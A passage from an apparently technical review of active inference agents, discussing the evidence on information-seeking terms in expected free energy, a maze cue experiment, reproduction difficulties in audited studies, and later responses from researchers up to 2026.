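| Nuijten and de Vries | Four control tasks | 10 | PETS, MBPO, SAC | Missed the goal on three tasks | – |

In the three studies where agents needed the term, the reward was sparse and the term rewarded information about the model's parameters. The sign errors that Champion and colleagues found concern information about the hidden state. A reversed sign would have discouraged exploration in those three studies, but their agents explored more with the term, which suggests that the sign was right.

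Deep agents provide much less evidence on the effect of rewarding information about the hidden state. Nuijten and de Vries ran a clean test on a smaller problem, a maze in which a cue tells the agent which way is open. Agents without a reward for information did not seek out the cue. One version of the agent had the reward but could not base its later actions on what the cue revealed. It visited the cue in every episode but did no better than ordinary EFE planning. The experiment separates seeking information from being able to use it, which none of the audited studies did. An equivalent test for a deep agent would need a learned world model, something relevant out of view, and a comparison of the same agent with and without a correctly signed information term.

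Independent checks are the weakest part of the evidence. Reading a program can reveal a mismatch, but only retraining the agent shows whether the mismatch matters. Champion and colleagues made the clearest attempt at retraining, and they report that they struggled to reproduce some published results, such as the Animal-AI experiment. They had no released code for that experiment, so they may have been missing a necessary detail.

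### Responses since 2023

Some of the original researchers knew of the criticisms. In the journal version, Champion and colleagues thank Fountas, Friston and others for discussions and feedback. They also describe the principle behind EFE as a subject of continuing work, which they took up in 2024 by comparing four formulas for EFE. Their program is public, so testing G¹ with a more suitable weight on the reward should be fairly easy.

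In *A Retrospective on Active Inference* (2024), which does not reply to the audit, Millidge writes that using neural networks in active inference succeeded but produced results similar to those of ordinary deep reinforcement learning, because the two methods are nearly the same. Millidge found no "particular secret sauce" that would improve performance on practical tasks, and sees no particular practical advantage over adding an exploration bonus where an algorithm needs one. Millidge built one of the audited agents, but knows the field closely only up to about 2021, before the sparse-reward experiments by Schneider and colleagues and by Nuijten and de Vries.

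Programs still depart from the theory, though some papers now state this openly. *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (2026) gives the usual formula for EFE, then explains that its agent uses disagreement among an ensemble of networks instead of computing the information term directly. The paper also studies the gap between a world model's prediction and its belief after an observation, the quantity that kept Champion and colleagues' agent pressing "down". It uses this gap to diagnose how much task-relevant information the model loses when it simulates the future, and keeps it separate from the agent's reward for exploring.
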